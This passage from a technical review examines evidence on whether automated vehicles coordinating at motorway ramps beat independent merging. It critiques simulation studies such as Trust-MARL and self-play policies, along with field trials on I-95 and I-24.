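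The outcome of training depends heavily on the starting point. If both vehicles begin by choosing at random, the mainline vehicle gains 3 seconds on average by yielding, while the merging vehicle gains only 1 second by waiting. Vehicles that learn at similar speeds should then reach "merge and yield". Researchers can therefore influence the outcome by choosing the situations in which training begins.

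Policies are harder to train in denser traffic. *Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention* (2025) presents a method that trained stably in dense mixed traffic, where common baselines failed to learn a proper policy. A large gain over a baseline that never learned to merge shows that the training method works, but it is little evidence of how much coordination helps.

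Some methods train policies differently for different types of partner. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning-Based Behavior-Aware Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a leader-follower game between an automated vehicle and a human driver, and a cooperative game between vehicles of the same type. This includes two human drivers, although they cannot agree on anything beforehand.

### Trust-MARL in detail

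Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, designed CAVs that cooperate only with vehicles that have recently helped them. Each CAV keeps a trust score *T* between 0 and 1 for each neighbour, starting at 0.5. After an interaction the score becomes

0.4*T* + 0.6δ,

where δ is 1 if the neighbour's action helped the CAV reach its goal and 0 if it did not. The score sets a cooperation factor, λ = (*T* − 0.4)/0.6, with a minimum of 0. The CAV's reward in training is then

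(1 − λ) × its own reward + λ × the average reward of its neighbours,

with more trusted neighbours counting for more in the average.

These settings make trust change very quickly. One helpful act raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 and λ from 0.17 to 0.67. One unhelpful act lowers even a perfect score to 0.4, where λ is 0, and a neighbour who had no reason to help also counts as unhelpful. The CAV behaves much like a player of tit for tat, who copies the other player's last move. After three helpful acts in a row, λ is 0.95, and the CAV almost ignores its own reward. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the car that considered only the other driver's reward did worst.

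The CAV's own reward has three equally weighted parts. The CAV loses one point for being less than 4 metres behind the vehicle ahead, one for each metre per second by which its speed differs from 30, and one for each unit of jerk. Driving 1 metre per second too slowly is therefore penalised as much as following at just under 4 metres, a headway of 0.13 seconds at 30 metres per second. The formula has no separate penalty for a collision.

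The trust score also determines which game a CAV plays when it wants to change lanes. If it trusts the vehicle behind the gap, it invites that vehicle to cooperate. If the other vehicle is a CAV and accepts, the two choose the actions with the best joint payoff. If the CAV gets no reply, as with any human driver, it plays a Stackelberg game using estimated probabilities for the other's response. Training starts with only CAVs in light traffic, then adds human drivers and more traffic in stages.

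Pan and colleagues tested the system in SUMO on a 10-kilometre, two-lane motorway with one ramp. They used four penetration rates (0%, 30%, 70% and 100%) and three levels of demand (300, 600 and 900 vehicles an hour), with a fifth of the vehicles on the ramp. Each combination ran for a warm-up hour and then five hours of measurement, with ten random variations. Simulated human drivers followed the intelligent driver model and a standard lane-change model.

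This study includes a direct comparison of independent learners with vehicles trained to cooperate. At the highest demand, Pan and colleagues report these collision rates:

| Who is driving | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 10.5% |
| CAVs with fixed rules | 5.2% |
| CAVs that learn independently | 4.0% |
| CAVs using a game and trust, without learning | 3.2% |
| CAVs with the full Trust-MARL system | 2.5% |

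Most of the fall from 10.5% to 2.5% comes from replacing human drivers with CAVs that follow fixed rules. Independent learning accounts for another 1.2 percentage points, and the full system for 1.5 more. The fixed rules come from a published strategy for cooperative merging, so the baseline may already include some coordination, although Pan and colleagues describe the rule-based CAVs as lacking adaptability.

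The full system also recovered faster when penetration dropped suddenly from 70% to 30%. Mainline flow took 410 seconds to return to 90% of its earlier level, compared with 820 seconds for independent learners.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning together, because the full system adds trust, a game and a cooperative reward all at once. Pan and colleagues ran a further test that removed these parts one at a time. According to the column headings, the full system cut travel time by 3.8% relative to the rule-based CAVs, learning alone by 5.4% and the game alone by 6.8%. Yet Pan and colleagues describe the full system as the best, so either the headings or that conclusion must be wrong.

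The traffic is also much lighter than the label "high density" suggests. At 900 vehicles an hour, each mainline lane carries 360 before the ramp, or one vehicle every 10 seconds. A good motorway lane can carry more than five times as many. At 30 metres a second, the 10 kilometres should take about 330 seconds, but with every vehicle a CAV the average was 780 seconds (46 km/h) under the fixed rules and 700 seconds (51 km/h) under the full system. Something in the simulation, perhaps an excessive reaction to merging vehicles, is slowing traffic that should flow freely under almost any rule.

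The collision rates are implausible too. Even 2.5% of the 180 ramp vehicles an hour would be four or five collisions every hour. Pan and colleagues sometimes call these events conflicts, so the rate may include near misses. The ranking of the methods may still be informative, but the size of the gains is weak evidence of what would happen on a real ramp.

### Policies that train against copies of themselves

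In *self-play*, one policy controls every vehicle in the simulation, so as it improves, so do the other vehicles it encounters. Each vehicle still earns its own reward, but the policy learns from the experience of all of them, so vehicles on the mainline can use what was learned on the ramp.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method at Apple on a very large scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In a full training run of less than ten days, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres. The reward covered reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The weights on these goals varied randomly between vehicles, and no vehicle could see another's weights or destination. The policy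 therefore had to cope with cautious drivers, reckless ones and a few who drove against the traffic.

No vehicle was rewarded for helping others, yet the vehicles learned to merge in turn, like a zipper. This skill was tested at several points in training by blocking all but one lane of a multi-lane highway.

| Steps of experience | Behaviour at the blocked lanes |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Vehicles leave their lanes and crash |
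| 1 billion | They avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | They start to merge, but those in the far left lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Those in the far left lane sometimes get through |
| 100 billion | All get through reliably, without incident |

In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without signals, and the policy became reliable only at the end of training, after a trillion steps.

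Vehicles can learn to merge in turn without a shared reward because a collision is bad for both, and they can use small differences in position to decide who goes first. People in Siebinga and colleagues' driving simulator used the same kind of cue. A policy trained on both sides of many merges can learn what each side will do. Self-play therefore trains vehicles to fit in with one another, and in this sense it produces a coordinated policy even though they exchange no messages.

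The tests measured whether vehicles got past the obstruction, not how long they took. A policy that got everyone through slowly would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that the merging order was close to the social optimum.

In a longer simulation, where every vehicle ran the trained policy and was set to put safety first, vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the simulation because every vehicle in it follows the same conventions. The researchers stress that all their work was in simulation and largely left out the problem of seeing the road.

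Self-play does not always beat simpler training. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained to control a single car in simulated traffic with self-play policies trained to control that car and up to ten others. Their average scores on six tests were similar, although the self-play policies had twice as many training updates.

### Whether learned conventions work with strangers

Vehicles that train together can adopt a convention that other vehicles don't follow. Suppose manufacturer A's cars have learned "merge and yield", where the ramp car merges and the mainline car yields, and manufacturer B's have learned "wait and keep", where the ramp car waits and the mainline car keeps its speed. In the payoff table, two A cars lose 2 seconds in total and two B cars lose 4. When an A car on the ramp meets a B car on the mainline, neither gives way and they lose 20 seconds. When a B car on the ramp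 meets an A car on the mainline, both hold back and lose 6. If the four pairings are equally common, the average loss is 8 seconds, twice what it would be if every car followed B's convention.

A case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* demonstrates the problem using language models instead of trained driving policies. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. A third model described each scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions, the experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts will occur. The models are also several generations old.

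*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tested policies trained on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers hope to use them. They staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car approaching from a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. One policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions, but the policy followed an unusual convention in which the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

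The policy had no reward for giving way at stop lines, and it apparently learned another way to settle who goes first. Two copies of the policy agree on the order, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first. One fault that Sisask and colleagues list is that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In one type of failure, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The policy's vehicle and the oncoming one stopped in time, but then neither moved.

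Some of these faults may come from the smaller scale of training. The better of the two Tartu policies learned from 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Among cars that followed a standard driver model, the Tartu policy collided in 2.2% of scenes and Gigaflow's policy in 0.43%.

A small amount of human driving data can move a policy towards human conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play, rewarding it only for reaching its destination without colliding or leaving the road. When it drove one car among vehicles that replayed the recorded paths of real drivers, it caused a collision in 2.1% of 10,000 scenes. They then trained a separate program to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised a second version of the self-play policy for straying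 far from it. The second version caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes. It also collided less often with copies of itself, in 0.2% of cases compared with 1.0% for the first version.

The policies trained with human data also took longer to finish a scene, about 6.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play alone. Judged only by travel time, self-play alone would look better, even though it caused three times as many collisions.

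Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars alone against the replayed recordings. These cars caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but had collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Cars seem to do better with the kind of traffic they trained with. Replayed drivers also cannot react to the trained cars, which Scarì and colleagues object to.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play policies with several kinds of partner in 1,000 difficult scenes, including merges. Scores run from 0 to 100, with zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A self-play policy averaged 59 among cars trained in the same way, 45 among cars following the intelligent driver model and 37 among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play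 policies overfit to the partners they train with.

The paper's figures weaken that conclusion. A planner based on the intelligent driver model, which has no training partners to overfit to, also scored lower among replayed drivers than among self-play cars, at 12 compared with 21. Its score dropped by about 41%, compared with 38% for the self-play policy. Replayed traffic seems harder for both, probably in part because it doesn't react. The self-play policy does worse among replayed drivers, but overfitting may explain little of the difference.

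Results for motorways are more encouraging. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) reports that a policy trained by self-play matched recordings of real highway traffic more closely than earlier self-play methods and classical driver models, without further training on those recordings. But matching the overall pattern of speeds and positions is easier than negotiating with a human driver over a gap that both want. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people, and uses a model of human driving to guide self-play.

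### Comparing the results

The table compares the controllers with usable figures, including two from earlier sections. A dash means the main comparison has no figure for that measure.

| Study and controller | Simulator | Baseline | Penetration rate | Demand | Delay | Throughput | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategies for Coordinated Merging of Vehicles at Ramps*, rule-based coordination | SUMO | Uncontrolled merging | Mixed traffic | – | −32% | – | – |
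| Pan and colleagues, independent learners | SUMO | Rule-based CAVs | 100% | 900 an hour | Shorter travel time | – | 5.2% to 4.0% |
| Pan and colleagues, full system | SUMO | Rule-based CAVs | 100% | 900 an hour | Travel time −10% | +10% to 15% | 5.2% to 2.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, game table with hedging | Replayed recordings | Trajectory game (iLQGame) | One automated car | As recorded | Slower to move across | – | 5 to 0 in 100 scenes |
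| Song, cautious CAVs that do not communicate | Traffic-flow equations | Human drivers only | 50% | At capacity | – | −7% | – |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, self-play with human data | PufferDrive | Self-play alone | One automated car | As recorded | Scenes 68% longer | – | 2.1% to 0.7%, at fault |

The throughput figure for Pan and colleagues' full system, a gain of 10% to 15% over the next-best controller in the first 90 minutes, comes from a separate run. Demand in that run varied, peaking at 1,000 vehicles an hour on the mainline and 250 on the ramp. A merge with spare capacity lets through everyone who arrives, whichever controller is used, so a gain at such low demand means that the other controllers were causing jams.

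Most of the baselines are weak. A coordinated policy that beats uncontrolled merging doesn't show that vehicles need to coordinate, because a good independent policy might beat it too. Only Pan and colleagues compare cooperative vehicles with independent learners, and their independent learners achieve nearly half of the full system's reduction in collisions. Their comparison doesn't include a ramp meter. In San Diego, a ramp meter briefly restored nearly 10% of the outflow without any change to the vehicles, so a coordinated policy should have to beat ramp metering too.

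The simulated people are a more serious weakness. In most of these studies they follow a fixed formula or a recording, whatever the automated vehicles do. In self-play the other drivers do adapt, but they are copies of the policy. Real drivers also adapt, and some of Reddy and colleagues' participants did so within minutes. If CAVs regularly open gaps for one another, human drivers may learn to take them. Song's is the only study in the table in which human drivers treat CAVs differently from other cars, and the only one in which automation reduces throughput. Song assumed this difference in behavior instead of measuring it, but the contrast with the other studies shows how much the result depends on the model of human drivers.

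The standard model of human drivers can also make driving too easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a simple planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores competitively on a widely used benchmark, because the surrounding cars are predictable and cooperative. The model may also understate what coordination can achieve in dense traffic, because its drivers never hesitate when a queue starts to move, and Han and colleagues attribute the capacity drop to that hesitation.

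Coordination should matter most when a merge is near capacity, because each hesitation then delays a whole queue, but the evidence is weakest for those conditions. Pan and colleagues test only demand far below capacity, and the tests on recorded scenes last only a few seconds and follow one car. Song's simulation reaches capacity, but its CAVs do not coordinate.

Results at different penetration rates are hard to interpret for similar reasons. At a 30% penetration rate, only 9% of merges involve two CAVs, so agreements between CAVs should achieve little. A large gain at that rate would probably come from shorter headways, faster reactions or CAVs that yield to everyone. Pan and colleagues report that the full system's collision rate at the highest demand falls below 3% once penetration passes 70%, but they ran no tests between 30% and 70%, so they cannot locate a threshold.

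The simulation also can't test the prediction that the first altruistic vehicles may achieve nothing because human drivers refill the lane those vehicles leave. At 360 vehicles an hour in each lane, neither lane is crowded enough for drivers to gain much by switching. A useful test would raise demand to near capacity, increase the penetration rate in small steps, and run long enough for human drivers to change lanes in response.

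## What tests on real roads show

Tests with real drivers are rarer and smaller than simulations. These tests range from volunteers in linked driving simulators to a hundred cars in rush-hour traffic. The tests closest to ordinary traffic give researchers the least control over the conditions they compare.

### Car and truck drivers in linked simulators

The driver pairs Siebinga and colleagues studied could communicate only through how they drove. In *Connectivity-Based Cooperative Ramp Merging in Multimodal and Mixed Traffic Environment*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) linked a car simulator to a truck simulator and gave some drivers speed advice. The simulated road copied a ramp in Riverside, California, and carried 2,400 vehicles an hour, or 60% of capacity.

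Seven volunteers drove the car, and the same member of the research team drove the truck each time. Each volunteer made eight recorded runs, four on the ramp and four on the mainline. In each position, the advice went once to both drivers, once to neither, once to only the car driver and once to only the truck driver. The table gives the median of each run's smallest headway and the median standard deviation of speed.

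| Vehicle | Smallest headway, no advice | Smallest headway, advice | Speed variation, no advice | Speed variation, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainline car | 0.75 s | 1.76 s | 1.68 m/s | 1.43 m/s |
| Ramp car | 0.73 s | 0.74 s | 1.68 m/s | 1.66 m/s |
| Mainline truck | 1.11 s | 1.11 s | 1.14 m/s | 1.19 m/s |
| Ramp truck | 1.04 s | 1.03 s | 0.92 m/s | 0.77 m/s |

The mainline car's smallest headway was 135% larger with advice than without it. Wu and colleagues report an increase of 57% because they divide the gain by the headway with advice rather than by the headway without it. *Driving data from multi-human-in-the-loop simulation experiments* (2022), the page for the study's published recordings, also gives 57%. Calculated the usual way, speed variation fell by 15% for the mainline car and 16% for the ramp truck, not the reported 17% and 19%.

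Without advice, mainline car drivers usually sped up to get past the merging truck. With advice, they usually slowed early and left it a gap, which is a change from keeping speed to yielding in the payoff table. Letting the truck go first probably saves time because trucks accelerate more slowly. At the simulator's maximum accelerations, a truck needs about 8 seconds to regain 10 metres a second, and a car about 3. But the study measured headway and smoothness, not delay.

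The headway result has other weaknesses. Each median for the mainline car comes from only 14 runs. A driver who passes the truck closes up on another vehicle, so part of the increase may reflect the changed order of vehicles. The researchers asked volunteers to follow the advice as well as they could, but in one run a driver ignored it and drove much as drivers did without it. The same truck driver took part in all 56 runs, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the driver learned what to expect.

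### Trials with two and five cars

The University of California, Riverside, and Toyota tried speed advice on the road with two cars. Liao, Oswald and colleagues, in *Cooperative Ramp Merging with Vehicle-to-Cloud Communications*, describe a system in which the cars exchange data with a server once a second over the mobile network. The server works out how the following car should accelerate, and a display turns this into a speed for the driver. In simplified form, the advised acceleration is

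*a* = −*k*[*e* + γ(*v* − *v*′)],

where *e* is how many metres too far forward the following car is, *v* is its speed, *v*′ is the speed of the car it should follow, and *k* and γ are constants. A car that is too far forward or too fast therefore gets advice to slow down. In the experiment's settings, travelling 1 metre per second too fast counted as much as being 5 metres too far forward. The calculation allows for the time messages take to arrive, and the server also corrects for a driver's typical errors in following the advice.

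The mainline car started 430 metres from the merge point at 17 metres per second, and the ramp car started 400 metres away at 4.5 metres per second. If the ramp car had accelerated at 2 metres per second squared to match the mainline car's speed, the two would have arrived about half a second apart, so they were in conflict. The system reduced the variance of acceleration by 13% and its average size by 12.5%. The poster that reports these figures does not explicitly state the baseline, and a test with two cars cannot show what happens to a queue behind them.

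The US Federal Highway Administration tested cooperative merging with automated speed control. Ma, Leslie and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of a Freeway Bundled Connected Automated Vehicle Application*, built on an earlier proof of concept by Raboy and colleagues (2017), in which cars used radar and radio messages to carry out a cooperative lane change. The new test used five Cadillac SRX cars on the I-95 Express Lanes in Virginia, mostly late at night. It had four steps:

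1. Four cars formed a platoon on the mainline, with each follower using radio messages and radar to keep its distance.
2. A roadside unit stopped the fifth car on the ramp, where a ramp meter would normally be.
3. The unit kept comparing how long the fifth car and the last car in the platoon would take to reach the end of the merge area. It released the fifth car once that car would arrive a safe distance behind.
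4. The fifth car accelerated under commands sent ten times a second and joined the back of the platoon.

The merge took 35 seconds on average in four automated runs and 36 seconds when people drove. Ma and colleagues attribute the similar times to the same ramp and platoon speed, and to similar acceleration. But the automated cars kept steadier distances. Their headways settled about 64 seconds after the merge, while the human drivers' headways never met the researchers' standard for stability.

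The cars in the test had nothing to negotiate. The platoon software allowed cars to join only at the rear, so the roadside unit in effect imposed "wait and keep", and no mainline car had to yield. In the manual runs, the leading driver told the merging driver by radio when to go. The test therefore compared two ways of coordinating a merge, and neither involved independent merging.

Ma and colleagues also used the measured headways to project capacity. In a platoon of ten, the first car follows the platoon ahead at 1.5 seconds, an assumed figure, and the other nine follow at the measured 0.84. The lane then carries

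10 × 3,600 / (1.5 + 9 × 0.84) ≈ 3,970 vehicles an hour.

If the last car is merging and needs 1.5 seconds, capacity falls to about 3,700, which is 58% above the simulated figure of 2,350 for human drivers. Nearly all of this gain comes from short headways. The estimate also assumes that every car is equipped, platoons stay full and no human driver cuts in.

*Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) warns that results from a few vehicles may not carry over to whole streams of traffic. The five-car trial shows that the equipment can time a merge, but its traffic conditions were simulated because the researchers could not create a jam on the road.

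### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities and partners, ran a much larger test, putting 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 for five days (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes it as the largest field test, as of 2023, of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the aim was to cut the fuel use of all traffic by controlling a small number of cars. Ramp meters and variable speed limits, by contrast, act only at fixed places.

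Almost all the cars were Nissan Rogues. Hired drivers steered them and kept to assigned lanes, while a small computer in each car changed the cruise-control speed by electronically imitating button presses. Because the software controlled only speed, this was Level 1 automation on SAE's scale, although *Control of multi-agent systems* calls it Level 2. The cars were not automated vehicles in the strict sense, though the consortium calls them that.

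A central server combined commercial traffic data, updated every minute, with each test car's own speed, reported every second. From these it estimated the speed of traffic along each lane and published a target. In its basic form, the target at position *x* was the average speed over the next *w* metres:

*v*\*(*x*) = (1/*w*) ∫ *v*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *x* to *x* + *w*.

Suppose traffic is moving at 30 metres a second over the next kilometre and at 10 over the kilometre after that. With *w* set to 2,000 metres, the target is 20 metres a second. The car slows well before it reaches the jam, which may have cleared by the time the car arrives, and the drivers behind it slow gently instead of braking hard.

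The cars therefore shared a plan, so the test was partly one of coordination. But the full title of Jang and colleagues' article describes the learned controllers as "single-agent". Each car learned to drive by itself and was rewarded for driving smoothly, for low fuel use in the vehicles around it and for staying close to the plan.

The test is somewhat relevant to merges because, where the server found a fixed bottleneck, it could tell cars to slow down upstream so that fewer vehicles arrived at once. This works like a ramp meter applied to the mainline, and Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad's experiment in San Diego suggests that holding back arrivals can prevent the capacity drop. Before the road test, the researchers simulated a bottleneck modelled on a weaving section. They represented it as a zone where speed fell as density rose, so they included the slowdown that lane changes cause but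 not the decisions to change lanes.

The organisers first considered sending all the cars round one loop, but feared that this would overload an exit ramp and back traffic up onto the motorway. They therefore divided the cars between two overlapping routes.

The test cannot show how coordinated vehicles would decide who goes first, because its software set only speeds and the cars had no procedure for asking one another for a gap. There were also too few cars for them to merge with one another often. As a rough guess, if each car took half an hour to complete its route, the fleet would pass a given point about 200 times an hour. Four full lanes carry about 7,000 vehicles an hour, so the cars would make up about 3% of traffic. If they were mixed in at random, fewer than one merge in a thousand would involve two of them.

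A car that slows early also opens a gap ahead of itself. The gap gives merging drivers more room but encourages cut-ins by drivers who could have stayed in their lane, as in Song's model of cautious vehicles. The consortium prepared a separate controller to recover smoothly after a cut-in. For the study of merging, the most useful result would be how often drivers moved into the gaps and whether this cancelled the benefit.

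The published results support the claim that automated cars can smooth traffic, but they measure the total effect less clearly. In rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24, one automated car reduced the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the consortium's overview of the experiment, lists its main contributions as a roadmap for large tests in live traffic and the lessons learned. Its abstract gives no figure for fuel or time saved on the road.

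The larger savings come from simulations in which the controlled cars' paths were calculated for a known, recorded vehicle ahead. One controlled car cut the fuel use of its platoon by up to 10%, and eight cars in a larger platoon cut it by 24%. On the road, the movements of the vehicle ahead are not known in advance, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) likewise estimates what smoothing could achieve, rather than what the 100 cars achieved.

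Measuring the effect on surrounding traffic is hard even with excellent equipment. Tennessee had just finished installing 276 cameras along about four miles of the motorway to track every vehicle. The tracking software loses vehicles behind bridges and between groups of cameras, so each trip through the site is first recorded as at least ten fragments that other software has to join. The consortium also tested several controllers over only five mornings, and rush-hour traffic varies from morning to morning.

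On the same road, researchers have also coordinated traffic without equipment in cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes how several learned controllers set the speed limits on electronic signs, and uses the cameras to study how drivers respond. Every driver can see the signs, whatever the penetration rate. But Ma and colleagues note that drivers do not respond consistently to suggested speeds, and a sign cannot tell a particular driver to make room for another.

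### Robotaxis and trucks in ordinary service

Commercial automated vehicles drive far more miles than those in any trial, but their operators do not run controlled comparisons. Waymo's recordings show how human drivers cut in ahead of its cars, and Soni and colleagues used a disguised car to test the same behaviour on a quiet road. Neither source includes a merge between two automated vehicles.

Waymo stopped driverless rides on American motorways in November 2026 (Pejakovic, *Waymo stoppt fahrerlose Autos auf US-Autobahnen*, 18 November 2026). California had barred the cars from its freeways a week earlier, after incidents that are weak evidence of how well they merge. According to Fortune (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026), the stop was the company's second such pause of the year, and service on city streets continued. While the pause lasts, Waymo's driverless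 service will produce no new evidence about motorway merging.

Robotaxis from different companies now meet on city streets. *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post (Herger, 2026), links to a video, filmed by pedestrians, of a standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, and mentions earlier standoffs between two vehicles. Herger argues that developers trained these cars to handle human drivers, and that other robotaxis behave differently. This explanation would fit the problem of learned conventions that work badly with strangers. The standoff could also have happened because all three cars were cautious and each waited for another to move, as when both drivers in the payoff table hold back. One short post is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right or how common standoffs are.

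Nothing in the post indicates that the three cars exchanged messages. Robotaxis can negotiate without messages through their movements, as human drivers do. Cars in one fleet could also share plans through their operator's servers, without an industry standard, but I found little public evidence on whether any operator does this at merges. Using messages to prevent standoffs between different companies' cars would be harder, because the competitors would need an agreement.

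Trucks may matter more than robotaxis at motorway ramps because they are long, accelerate slowly and spend most of their time on motorways. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to study how drivers near ramps respond as automated trucks become more common (*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*). Wu and colleagues' truck had a human driver, so their result does not show how people would treat a driverless one.

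### How many vehicles can exchange merging messages

Outside test fleets, probably almost no vehicles on public roads can negotiate a merge by radio. Some cars on sale in Europe already broadcast their position and warn others of hazards, but a merging car cannot use these messages to ask for a gap. ETSI's work on messages for coordinating manoeuvres was still a preparatory study in 2024.

In 2017 the US road-safety regulator proposed requiring new cars to carry radios for exchanging safety messages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission chose a cellular-based technology for these messages and set an end date for the older type of radio, which Ma and colleagues' cars used. Carmakers can therefore choose whether to fit a radio, but the rules limit which types may use the reserved frequencies.

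Each manufacturer has a weak incentive to install merging radios, because the first car with one has no other car to communicate with, and two equipped cars will seldom meet at a merge until many cars have one. Florida International University's *Environment for Testing and Assessing Infrastructure Support* (2023), a draft report for Florida's transport department, says that cooperative automation is unlikely to have a high market share in the near term. It recommends that road operators extend the roadside equipment they already have, because the data would help them manage traffic even if few vehicles could cooperate.

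The Florida report's plan for testing cooperative merging relies on software simulation, one-tenth-scale model cars and a test track rather than ordinary roads. Its worked example, which combines ramp metering with cooperative merging, is a simulation.

### Coordinated and independent merging in dense traffic

None of these road tests compared coordinated merging with independent merging in dense public traffic. The Riverside and Federal Highway Administration trials coordinated merges between a few cars, without a jam around them. The Nashville test took place in dense traffic but did not coordinate merges.

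A direct comparison would use the same cars at the same ramp and switch their messages on and off for short periods, as the San Diego researchers did with ramp-meter rates. Nothing else about the cars would change, so any difference would come from coordination. Researchers would have to measure delay on both the ramp and the mainline, including delay to drivers several vehicles behind.

The cars could be a small share of traffic if the organisers timed them to meet at the ramp, but the effect could be hard to detect. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars managed 150 coordinated merges an hour, each avoiding a second of hesitation in a full lane. At 2-second headways, that would make room for 75 more vehicles an hour. The San Diego merge carried about 9,600 vehicles an hour before it jammed, so the gain would be less than 1% of the flow, and researchers would need many mornings to separate it from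 ordinary variation. If coordination also kept the merge from jamming, the gain could be nearer 10%, and researchers might detect it in a much shorter test.
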